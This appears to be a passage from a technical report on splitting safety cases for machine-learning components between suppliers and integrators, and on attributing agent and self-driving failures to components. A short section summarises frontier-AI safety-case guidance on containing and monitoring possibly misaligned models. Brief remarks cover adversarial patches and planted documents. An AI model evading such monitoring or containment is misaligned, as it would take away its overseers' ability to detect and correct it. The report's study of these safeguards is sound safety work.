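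Some of these tests can run automatically. In a four-month trial of Guo and colleagues' system, automatic tests reported 23 possible deteriorations in software agents, of which eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false alarms. In simulated updates, tests of the final output needed four times as many cases for the same statistical power. Old test cases are weaker evidence if the supplier has used them for retraining, so a claim based on the 3/p rule needs new cases.

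Waymo's December 2025 recall, issued after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses, shows that an update can matter even when average safety is good. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software beginning with the August 20, 2025 release, which suggests that this update introduced the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations, no collisions, and a validated fix that Waymo installed on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In a statement quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Waymo said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Driving near school buses is a small part of all driving, so failures there would hardly change that average.

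The fix may not have been enough. The NTSB is investigating a similar incident that occurred in Austin on January 12, 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update. The dates don't show whether perception or planning was at fault. In either case, Waymo needs to run a permanent set of school-bus tests on every release.

### Which test answers which question

| Question | Test | Who can run it | Main limitation |
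|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the component wrong, and for how long? | Component test on labelled sequences | Supplier, with conditions from the integrator | Doesn't measure harm |
| Which errors change the plan? | Planner-centric metric | Integrator, or supplier with the integrator's planner | Applies only to that planner |
| Which errors lead to harmful actions? | Error injection | Integrator, with error data from the supplier | Includes only errors in the model |
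| Does the planner fail even with correct input? | Simulation with perfect perception | Integrator | Says nothing about the component |
| Do the system's own actions make later perception worse? | Closed-loop simulation with the real component | Integrator | Simulated sensor data differ from real data |
| Does it work with real sensors, roads and users? | Supervised field trial | Integrator and operator | Too few trials for rare failures |
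| Did an update introduce new failures? | Old and new versions on the same cases, then in closed loop | Supplier for the component, integrator for the system | Finds only failures that the cases cover |
| Have the operating conditions changed? | Monitoring, with independent labels for a sample of raw data | Operator | Finds some problems only after harm |

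## Dividing the safety case between component supplier and integrator

A safety case explains which test results matter, why they apply to this system and what they leave out. This explanation is necessary because test results alone do not show that a car or an agent is safe enough to use. When the supplier and the integrator each hold part of the evidence, they have to agree on which claims each will argue for.

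### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues build their templates from three elements. A *claim* states a property, such as "the car stops for stationary vehicles in its lane". *Evidence* is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is usually too vague to test, so engineers break it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one, and any claim that nobody justifies becomes an assumption.

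Suppose a detector found 99 percent of stopped cars in recordings from a German city, and the integrator wants to use this result for driving in Leeds. The integrator must also argue that traffic in Leeds looks enough like the recordings. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a *side claim*, and note that people often omit such claims to save space. They also ask assessors to write down *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. If the recordings come from clear summer days, rain is a defeater. The engineers then have to test in rain, exclude it from the operating conditions or lower their confidence.

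In a *modular* safety case, the argument for a component is a separate module, and the argument for the whole system can rely on that module's conclusion without repeating the evidence. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) gives each guarantee its own module. The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions, so the supplier and integrator effectively have an *assume-guarantee contract*, in which the supplier guarantees the component's behaviour if the integrator ensures that the assumptions hold.

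### A sample contract for stopped cars

The laser-based detector in the stopped-car example could come with such a contract. The supplier might guarantee (the figures are invented) that within 35 metres of a stopped car in the lane, the detector will miss the car nine times in a row on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches in normal scenes and 1 in 1,000 in crowded ones.

| The supplier assumes | The integrator must show |
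|---|---|
| The car drives itself only in dry daylight, at up to 40 km/h | The car recognises rain and dusk in time to stop or hand over safely |
| The scanner is a named model at a stated height, with 10 frames a second | Every car meets this, including after repairs |
| The tracker keeps an object through eight missed frames | The released tracker does so |
| Nobody changes the weights or the confidence threshold | The installed version is the one the supplier tested |
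| "Crowded" means more than ten objects within 40 metres | How often approaches on the planned roads are crowded |

The guarantee limits runs of misses, so it does not assume that misses are independent. To support it with 95 percent confidence, the supplier would need about 30,000 normal approaches and 3,000 crowded ones with no run of nine misses.

The integrator then combines the guarantee with its own figures, much as in ISCaP. If 5 percent of approaches are crowded and the car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, the detector may lose a stopped car

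80 × ((0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.001)) = 0.0116 times an hour

or once every 86 hours. In a city where 30 percent of approaches are crowded, the figure is once every 34 hours, with the same detector and the same guarantee. To keep crashes from this cause below one in a million hours in the first city, the integrator has to show that the rest of the car prevents all but about 1 in 11,600 of these losses from ending in a crash. The supplier has no evidence about that.

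Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose contracts that the parties update with data from the road. They split the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate guarantee for each. Confidence in a guarantee has three parts that add up to 1: belief that it holds, disbelief, and uncertainty. After n observations the uncertainty is

u = W / (n + W)

where W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here 2 (found or missed). The 1,479 normal frames in the stopped-car test would leave an uncertainty of 0.001, and the 67 crowded frames 0.029. An integrator could see from these figures which situation needs more data, which a single miss rate would hide. But successive video frames are not separate trials, so counting each one makes the uncertainty shrink much faster than it should.

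Herd and colleagues suggest that a detector's guarantee could serve as evidence for the assumptions in a planner's contract. They tested only individual components and left the combination for future work.

### AMLAS for a stop-sign detector

Developers can use AMLAS to produce the component's half of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the six AMLAS stages to a camera-based stop-sign detector. Each stage ends with a piece of the safety case, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of showing claims, assumptions and evidence as linked boxes. AMLAS supplies the diagrams with blanks for the details of the component.

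In the first stage, which sets the scope, engineers derive three requirements from the vehicle's speed, brakes and decision-making. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. These limits depend on the components that use the detector's output. For example, at 10 frames a second, the limit on false reports allows up to 360 false frames an hour, which is acceptable only if the tracker ignores isolated reports.

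In the second stage, developers turn these requirements into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues choose an average precision of at least 0.90, a score that also depends on how well the reported boxes overlap the true ones. The model must keep this score at different levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with partly hidden or damaged signs. Developers have to justify the threshold, which would be difficult here because a detector that found only 90 percent of signs, with no false alarms, would score 0.90 while missing twice as many signs as the first requirement allows.

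Third, the data must be relevant to the planned use, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete, which in this example means covering every viable combination of the listed conditions. The conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the same example, with a dataset of about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type. Even if many combinations never occur, few of the others can have more than one or two images of each type of sign. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images, so the integrator needs to know which results depend on them.

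A change to the data can also change the component's output. The images contained too few examples of some wildlife warning signs, so the developers merged those signs into one class. The planner would then receive the same label for several signs, and its builders would have to know that.

In the fourth stage, training, developers log their decisions, train many candidate models, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. In the fifth stage, verification, they test the chosen model on data not used in its development. In Hawkins, people outside the development team create this dataset and deliberately include hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The detector's score stays at 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on a scale of how strongly the software alters the image. A car cannot measure haze on that scale, so someone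 has to convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres before the integrator can set a limit.

The last stage is deployment. Engineers list the assumptions the detector's safety depends on, then test it in its intended surroundings. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also monitor the detector in use and check from time to time whether the requirements are still right. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they had to go back to the hazard analysis because use in clinics revealed a hazard they had not foreseen. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

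AMLAS does not assign its stages to particular companies. The integrator has the information needed for the first and last stages, and the supplier has it for the third, fourth and fifth. They have to work on the second together, because a threshold like 0.90 links performance in the supplier's tests to safety on the roads where the integrator's system will operate.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and parts built for an assumed car

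Hawkins wrote his example for BSI, the British standards body, to show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800. He also co-wrote AMLAS, so the close match between the two is not independent support for either.

The most useful addition for dividing responsibility is that developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system about any safety requirement the model does not fully meet, or meets for only part of its inputs. If the detector fails in thick fog, the supplier must tell the integrator, not just record the failure in its own files. The integrator can then add another sensor or keep the car out of fog above a certain level. Developers must also define the inputs, both by what the scene may contain and by technical properties such as image size and resolution. In Hawkins' example, a filter in front of the detector can reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe response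 from the car.

The example also shows how easily a requirement can be worded ambiguously. In Hawkins' version of the false-alarm requirement, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" when no sign exists. Read literally, this allows a false sign in 99 percent of frames. He presumably means the 1 percent limit in Paterson and colleagues' version, but two companies that share only the document could each defend a different reading. A formula, such as false detections divided by frames without a sign, would remove the ambiguity.

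Many suppliers finish a part before they know who will buy it. ISO 26262 has a procedure for this, the *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes a set of requirements and a type of vehicle, documents these assumptions and develops the part to fit them. The integrator later checks the assumptions against the real car. If they don't match, someone has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless. Ordinary off-the-shelf software, by contrast, may have no safety pedigree at all, as the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2025) points out. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8926, covers complex software that existed before the safety project began.

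ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to production road vehicles. It does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, but it does cover that AI's effects on the vehicle's safety (ISO, 2024). ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. In March, it dropped an earlier plan to publish the general requirements as another provisional specification, and on October 7 it registered projects for two full international standards, ISO 8800-1 on definitions and ISO 8800-2 on general requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists two supporting reports that began in June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

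A third edition of ISO 26262 is also in progress. Its part 8 covers change management and the qualification of software components, and according to ISO, the comment period on a working draft closed in March 2026. The training company Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2028. Companies that sign a supply contract now must therefore use the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2024 version of ISO/PAS 8800, and should agree on how to handle the new versions when they appear.

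### What the interface document should contain

Neither AMLAS nor Hawkins' example provides a form for the supplier to hand over. Judging from the errors, attacks and biases that reach a system's actions, the document needs at least these entries:

| | Driving detector | Shopping agent's captioner | Refund agent's retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating conditions** | Weather, light, speed, sensor model and position | Image size, product types, languages of printed text | Languages, document length, size of the collection |
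| **Error rates by condition and group** | Misses and how long they last, for adults and children, by day and night | Wrong and omitted details, by product type | Omissions for official wording and for customers' own |
| **Known weaknesses** | Unusual vehicles, adversarial patches | Small print, altered photos | Outdated and planted documents |
| **Meaning of confidence scores** | How many detections scored 0.9 are correct, in each condition | Whether the score covers the whole caption or each detail | Closeness to the request, not accuracy |
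| **Data provenance** | Where, when and with which sensors people recorded the data, and who labelled them | Sources of photos and captions | Sources and dates of the training texts |
| **Notice of updates** | Objects that only the new version misses | Details that only the new version omits | Whether the company must convert its documents again |

The integrator needs to know the provenance of the training data even if the test results are good, because the supplier may have trained the component on the same photos or documents used in the tests. Integrators can also use provenance to check whether they are affected when someone finds mislabelled or planted images in a dataset.

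The update notice needs the most care because a guarantee applies to only one version. Bloomfield and colleagues' notation includes a step called *substitution*, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. An integrator that keeps its old safety case after an update is relying on this step, but a higher average score does not show that the two versions are equivalent. The retrained network that got 784 new cases wrong was not equivalent to the old one for those cases.

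A useful update notice would list every guarantee in the contract and say whether the supplier retested it, dropped it or changed its assumptions. The supplier should send the notice before the update and keep the old version available while the integrator runs its own tests. This matters most when the component runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier could otherwise replace it without warning.

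Waiting to install an update until it has been tested can also be dangerous. If the supplier discovers an adversarial patch that makes the component miss pedestrians, the old version has a known weakness and the new one is untested in the car. The integrator may have to restrict where the car drives until it has finished testing. The supplier should therefore notify the integrator whenever it finds a serious weakness, even if it has no new version to offer. Likewise, the integrator should tell the supplier when it breaks an assumption in the sample contract, for example by raising the car's top speed, because only the integrator knows about the change.

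### Components without a guarantee

A general-purpose encoder often has no supplier who gives the guarantees these methods need. The developers who built CLIP into a robot, for example, had OpenAI's warning against deploying it but no guarantee on which to base a safety case. Someone who publishes an embedding model for free may not even state which languages or kinds of document it suits.

Most of AMLAS does not work for such a component. The first stage can still produce requirements for the robot, but the integrator can't check the encoder's training data in the third stage or read its development log in the fourth. The fifth stage requires verification data that is new to the model, and if the publisher doesn't disclose the encoder's training images, any public test set might be among them. The integrator can solve that problem by recording its own images after the encoder's release date.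 But testing on these images won't show why the encoder fails, and it will miss rare failures unless there are very many images.

Hawkins' example contains a mild version of the problem. To save computing time, its developers start from the weights of a detector used in an autonomous truck. They justify this by saying that trucks and cars encounter sufficiently similar scenes. The example sets detailed requirements for the new images but describes no check on the images used to train the truck's detector. If that detector had a rare weakness, only the later tests could find it.

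An integrator can respond by taking over the supplier's role. It keeps a fixed copy of the weights, writes the guarantee and collects the evidence. Since a vector has no correct value, the guarantee has to cover the encoder together with the part that uses its vectors, such as a detector trained on top of it. Published weights have an advantage here over a model on someone else's servers, because a stored copy never changes. The drawback is cost, since ten robot makers using the same encoder would each have to do this work, unless they shared it or paid a testing company to do it for a common use.

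The alternative is to design the system so that its safety depends less on the component. If the refund agent has to consult a register of current policies and cannot refund more than the order's price, the company needs only a weak claim about its retriever. A car can't reduce its dependence on perception this far, but a separate laser-based emergency brake would help. If neither approach brings the risk below the target, the integrator cannot justify using the component in that role, however well it scores on public tests.

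### Safety cases for frontier models and agents

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt safety cases, but mostly for the models and not for the products other companies build with them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an influential early proposal, asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, but its definition of developers excludes those who build products on a model. A company that connects a model to a retriever and a payment tool would need another safety case for the combination.

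OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the details. The documentation covers three layers: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model, and monitoring. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, which is in effect a search for defeaters. Any senior reviewer can veto the run, and a new flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

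OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups the company's protections by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while only staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. These protections resemble modules, but one company controls them all. They are mainly meant to stop a model from misbehaving or people from misusing it, whereas a retriever can cause harm by passing an outdated policy to a well-behaved model.

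One of OpenAI's guidelines would also be useful for perception components. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects. The publisher of an encoder would need a similar list of users in order to warn them. OpenAI can keep such a list for its internal models, but nobody has one for weights that anyone can download.

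For agents, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) comes closer to a division between supplier and integrator. The modules used to build an agent's tools come with guarantees, and whoever deploys the agent combines these to establish many of the assumptions the agent needs. The paper limits its claims about what this proves, because a record may show that a payment stayed within budget even though the service charged additional fees. In the refund agent, the supplier of the payment tool could prove that the tool never pays more than the order's price, but no proof about the software can show that the retrieved policy is current. The paper therefore also raises the question of who takes responsibility for the remaining assumptions and what happens if they fail.

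### Can safety be divided at all?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, would object to dividing the safety case at all. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that safety is an emergent property, which exists only in the system as a whole. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, and it makes no sense to call the valve safe without knowing what it is connected to.

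One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the touchdown sensors sent a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software took it to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could send such a signal. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal.

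A contract between the sensor supplier and the software developers would have saved the craft only if someone had thought to include the signal. Contracts cover the interactions that engineers foresee, and many accidents come from interactions they don't foresee. In Uber's crash in Tempe, for example, the detector kept registering an object, so it could have met a guarantee about missed objects, and the path predictor could have met a guarantee that assumed stable labels. Dividing the work may make such gaps harder to find, because each company can finish its own module and consider the job done.

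In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a related objection to safety cases for frontier AI. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because splitting the argument this way overlooks how the stages of development affect each other. They also object to arguments that a model is safe because tests before release found no problem. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months later, at least move the argument earlier, to training.

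Habli also co-wrote AMLAS, and the two positions are compatible. In AMLAS, an analysis of the whole system first determines what the detector must do. The supplier then claims only that the detector does it under stated conditions, so defenders of modular assurance do not have to claim that safe parts add up to a safe system. Paterson and colleagues agree that safety is a system-level issue and say that developers must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system. Written assumptions also help the integrator identify which parts of the argument to check again when something changes.

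This reply concedes that a car can be unsafe even if every supplier's guarantee is true, so the integrator still needs its own hazard analysis, closed-loop tests and argument about how the parts interact. Leveson's position also leaves work for the supplier. STPA, too, ends with constraints on particular parts, such as a limit on how long a detector may lose track of a pedestrian, and usually only the supplier has the data and expertise to show that the detector meets them.

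The share of the risk that the contracts capture is still disputed. An integrator could measure it by writing contracts for a detector, tracker and planner in advance, running the assembled car in closed-loop simulation, and counting the failures that occur while every guarantee and assumption holds. If most failures occurred this way, a modular safety case would give false confidence, and the integrator would do better to focus on the whole system. Herd and colleagues left combined contracts for later, so even this recent method does not yet provide such a count.

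## Finding which component caused a failure

*Failure attribution* means finding which component's error led to a failure. A contract specifies what each component was supposed to do, but by the time an agent pays the wrong amount or a car brakes too late, several components have often produced errors, many of which did not contribute to the failure.

### Correct one output and run the system again

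The most direct method is *counterfactual replacement*. Investigators replace one incorrect output with the correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the system continue from there. If the failure disappears, the incorrect output contributed to it.

Suppose the refund agent has paid for a return that came too late. The company first saves the record of the run, along with that day's models and documents, because the search index may change. It then marks every wrong output. In this run, the retriever ranked an outdated policy first, the language model misspelled the customer's name, and the same model later miscounted the days since the purchase. Next, the company replaces the outdated policy with the current one and reruns the agent from that point. If the agent now refuses the refund, the retrieval error was decisive. Correcting the name does not change the decision, so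 the company can rule that error out. If correcting the day count would also have stopped the payment, a common rule attributes the failure to the earlier of the two errors.

The rule favours early errors because correcting the last output before the action, such as the command to the brakes, would prevent almost any crash, whatever caused it.

One successful rerun proves little if the system behaves differently each time. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a failure may come from a real defect, chance in the model's sampling, the surroundings, or a mixture of these. The company should therefore also rerun the request several times without the correction. If 60 percent of those runs succeed, one success with the correction is weak evidence. Ten successes in a row would be stronger evidence, because they would happen about 0.6 percent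 of the time if the correction had no effect (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

Investigators have to rerun a car's failure in a closed-loop simulation. An image encoder's vectors have no correct values to substitute, so investigators can change its input instead, for example by replacing an altered product photo with the original.

### What the record has to contain

None of this works if the record is incomplete. These are the main things to log:

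| | Driving pipeline | Web agent | Document agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw input** | Sensor data from well before the failure | Screenshots and original photos | The request, and the documents as they were |
| **Perception output** | All detections with scores, including those below the threshold | The full caption and any score | Passages sent on, and the ranking of those left out |
| **What the next component received** | Tracked objects and predicted paths | The whole prompt | The whole prompt, including dates and authors |
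| **Decision and action** | Planned path and brake commands | The click and the request it sent | The tool call and the payment system's reply |
| **Versions and settings** | Software, thresholds, sensor positions | Models, prompts, sampling settings | Models, prompts, date of the search index |
| **Human involvement** | Actions of drivers and remote staff | The user's confirmations | Staff approvals |

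Raw sensor data take up the most space, but investigators may need them to find an object that the detector missed, because it won't appear in the list of detections. Investigators also can't tell which sensor failed from an estimate that already combines radar and camera data, like the one from the Ford in Philadelphia.

The inputs to each component matter as much as its outputs. If the refund agent's language model applies a 60-day limit, it may have misread a 30-day policy or correctly read an outdated one, and the output would be the same. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving out the inputs, using 220 failed runs of three agent systems for which experts had labelled the responsible component and the decisive step. With the complete record, an automated investigator identified the right component in 66 percent of cases and the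 right step in 30 percent. Without the inputs, the figures fell to 56 and 19 percent. Letting the investigator rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy on steps by another three percentage points.

### CanTest and navigation agents

Chen and colleagues, who studied agents that follow directions through a building, automated the replacement procedure in a tool called CanTest. It generates instructions for an agent in a simulated building and checks four of the agent's capabilities separately. They then tested whether correcting the capability that CanTest had blamed would rescue the failed task. The last column gives the lowest and highest results for three agents:

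| Capability | What CanTest compares it with | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels and positions of objects from a separate image model | 83.53–85.83% |
| Memory | A record of what was in view along the way | 81.30–83.64% |
| Planning | A near-optimal route from a program that has the whole map | 86.41–89.71% |
| Decision | The agent's own plan | 94.90–96.69% |

The decision check does not assess the quality of the plan. If an agent enters the wrong room because it followed a bad plan, it has made a planning error but no decision error.

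CanTest identifies the decisive error by correcting each wrong output in turn and replaying the rest of the task. It attributes the failure to the earliest error whose correction makes the task succeed. All four capabilities can act within one time step, so if correcting either the perception error or the planning error at that step would make the task succeed, this rule can't be used to choose between them.

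The repair rates are high, but by CanTest's definition they should be 100 percent, since an error counts as decisive only if correcting it makes the task succeed. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates for perception, memory and planning to how those errors spread. Variation between reruns might also explain part of the gap. A successful repair doesn't prove that CanTest identified the right capability, because giving a lost agent the correct route can also compensate for a perception error.

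CanTest needs an expert program or model that can supply the right output at each step, and Chen and colleagues have tried it only in simulation. To use it after a real crash, people would first have to label the recordings.

### The first mistake or the missed check

Unlike CanTest, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the error and missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then. Suppose a second model in the refund agent has to check each policy's date before a payment and overlooks an expired one. The retriever caused the wrong payment under CanTest's rule, but the second model caused it under the other rule.

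Either answer can help an engineer decide what to repair. But always blaming the missed check has a serious drawback when assigning responsibility, because it can leave out earlier errors. It would attribute the Tempe crash to the safety driver, who was the last check, and omit the unstable labels, the discarded positions and the braking delay. An investigation should therefore report the earliest decisive error and every later chance to stop it. Even with a written rule, the experts who labelled the 220 runs did not always agree at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

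### Automated diagnosis from the record

Many tools try to find the cause by reading the record of a run, without rerunning anything. AgentEval (Guo and colleagues) uses a language model to score every step from 1 to 5. If a failed step received its input from another failed step, AgentEval traces the failure back to the earlier step, and if there are several, it picks the one with the lowest score. It identified the root cause correctly in 72 percent of cases, while human experts agreed with each other in 81 percent. Scoring the steps without using the links between them identified the root cause in only 38 percent.

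Of AgentEval's errors, 41 percent involved separate failures that met at one step. In 33 percent the true cause lay at least three steps back, and in 26 percent the step that caused the failure scored just above the pass mark. In 72 percent of the errors, AgentEval's answer was at most one step from the true cause. Being off by one step is a small inconvenience for an engineer looking for a bug, but in the refund agent it could place responsibility on the wrong company, because the retriever and the language model are one step apart and may come from different suppliers.

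Replacement can catch some of these mistakes. When Guo and colleagues corrected the supposed root cause in 30 failed runs, later steps improved in 26 of them. In a trial at one company, AgentEval traced 23 percent of a customer-service agent's failures to a bug in the policy-retrieval step that cut text short. Fixing it lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points.

Failures that involve images are harder to diagnose. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, collected 270 failed runs, 163 by simulated robots and 107 by agents using a computer. In one of them, an agent read a grade on a worksheet as A instead of B at step 26. At step 75 it applied a full allowance instead of 80 percent, and at step 83 it entered too large an amount. The researchers asked five language models, with and without tools for searching the record, to diagnose such failures. The best combination overall was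 GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex tools:

| Part of the diagnosis | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Overall | 45.51 |
| Locating the source of the failure | 39.26 |
| Classifying the error | 35.56 |
| Citing evidence | 75.71 |
| Giving explanations of links that the record supports | 84.92 |
| Reconstructing the actual links between errors | 2.91 |

The last score is so low partly because a link counts only if the errors at both ends match the experts' diagnosis in step and type. The score above it may be too high, because GPT-5.6 Sol also helped judge whether the explanations had support. Even so, a model can give a well-supported explanation without finding the path from error to failure.

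*Fine-MFA* also gives a reason to be cautious about replacement. The researchers restarted failed tasks just before the decisive error and told the agents exactly what had gone wrong, but the agents still completed only about 32 percent of them. One robot agent fetched a can that it had previously failed to pick up, then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. Because a rerun can fail through a new mistake, a second failure doesn't show that the corrected component was not responsible for the first.

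Another problem with long records is that a language model tends to settle on the first plausible cause and leave much of the record unread, as Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. They tested this on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1, while only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, however, the two instructions worked equally well, and on short records the extra rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones.

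### When one cause affects several components

Correcting one output at a time can misidentify the cause of a failure when two components fail for the same reason. Suppose low sun hides a pedestrian from both of a car's cameras. If the car brakes only when both cameras detect a pedestrian, correcting one of them changes nothing, so the test seems to show that neither camera was at fault. If the car brakes when either camera detects a pedestrian, correcting either one prevents the crash, so the test finds two causes. Neither result shows that the sun blinded both cameras, or that someone chose two sensors with the same weakness.

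Investigators can look for a shared cause of failure by treating anything the components share as a separate component. For example, they can rerun a scene with the sun higher in the sky, or remove a forged policy from every collection that contains a copy. They can also correct several components' outputs at once, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 15 with four components to 1,023 with ten.

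A long misperception causes the same difficulty within one component. In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues assume that missing any 14 of 55 frames leads to a crash. If the detector missed 20, correcting any one of them leaves 19, which is still enough for a crash. Investigators therefore have to correct the whole sequence as one error. CanTest corrects one time step at a time, so it could fail to identify the misperception as a cause.

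### Dividing a failure rate between components

Over many runs, a company may want to know how much each component contributes to the failure rate. Suppose the refund agent handles 20 percent of requests wrongly. Its engineers rerun the same requests with the right documents supplied by hand (a perfect retriever), with the right decision made from whatever documents arrive (a perfect planner), or with both. The rates are invented:

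| | Actual planner | Perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual retriever** | 20% | 10% |
| **Perfect retriever** | 8% | 2% |

Perfecting the retriever removes 12 points if it comes first, but only 8 if the planner is already perfect. Perfecting the planner removes 10 points or 6. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is the average over every possible order:

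Retriever: (12 + 8) / 2 = 10 points

Planner: (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points

The two shares add up to 18 points, the whole drop from 20 to 2 percent. The remaining 2 points have other causes, such as a fault in the payment tool.

The same four rates can conceal different problems. Assume that no correction ever turns a success into a failure. Then these two sets of failures, in percent of all requests, both fit the rates above:

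| What would have prevented the failure | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only correcting the retriever | 8 | 6 |
| Only correcting the planner | 6 | 4 |
| Correcting either one | 4 | 6 |
| Only correcting both | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

The shares are 10 and 8 points in both cases. To tell the possibilities apart, the engineers have to compare the reruns of each request instead of the overall rates.

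The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for individual outcomes in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). To find an error's *degree of responsibility*, one counts the smallest number k of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this error alone:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In one of their examples, a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5. Each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, each supporter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. By the same rule, each of the 20 missed frames has a degree of 1/7.

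The two measures treat overlapping errors differently:

| A failure in the refund agent | Shapley share of each component | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever passes on an expired policy and the planner ignores its date, so correcting either would be enough | 1/2 | 1 |
| The retriever omits a notice that the planner would have ignored anyway, so both need correcting | 1/2 | 1/2 |

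Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they suit a company that has to divide a repair budget. Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they don't suit that purpose, but they show whether one correction would have prevented the failure.

### Causing a failure within stated limits

Neither measure establishes who deserves blame. The sample contract allows the detector to lose a stopped car on 1 in 10,000 normal approaches. If it does so once and the car crashes, replacement may show that the detector's error was decisive. But the supplier has still kept its promise, and the integrator was responsible for making the rest of the car cope with such losses.

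Investigators can't conclude from a single loss that the supplier broke the contract either. They need to count losses over many approaches. If the guarantee were true, five or more losses in 10,000 normal approaches would occur less than 0.4 percent of the time, so a count that high would be strong evidence against it. Investigators also have to check that the integrator kept to the contract's assumptions, for example that the car was not driving at dusk.

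Comparing a retriever with a perfect one overstates its supplier's responsibility for failures, because the supplier never promised a perfect retriever. Suppose the refund agent fails in 20 percent of cases, and would fail in 15 percent with a retriever that only just met its guarantee and in 8 percent with a perfect one. A perfect retriever would then remove 12 percentage points of failures, of which 5 come from the supplier's broken guarantee and 7 from errors that the guarantee allowed.

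Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a publisher who doesn't know that a robot uses its encoder may have caused an injury but have little blame in this sense. A court would ask different questions, including which side has the burden of proof.

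### What outsiders could learn about Waymo and school buses

Outsiders usually have neither the full record nor the software. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's first investigation on October 17, cites media reports as the reason. Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter that cited 19 documented cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin. People outside the company could count the violations but couldn't see why the cars drove on.

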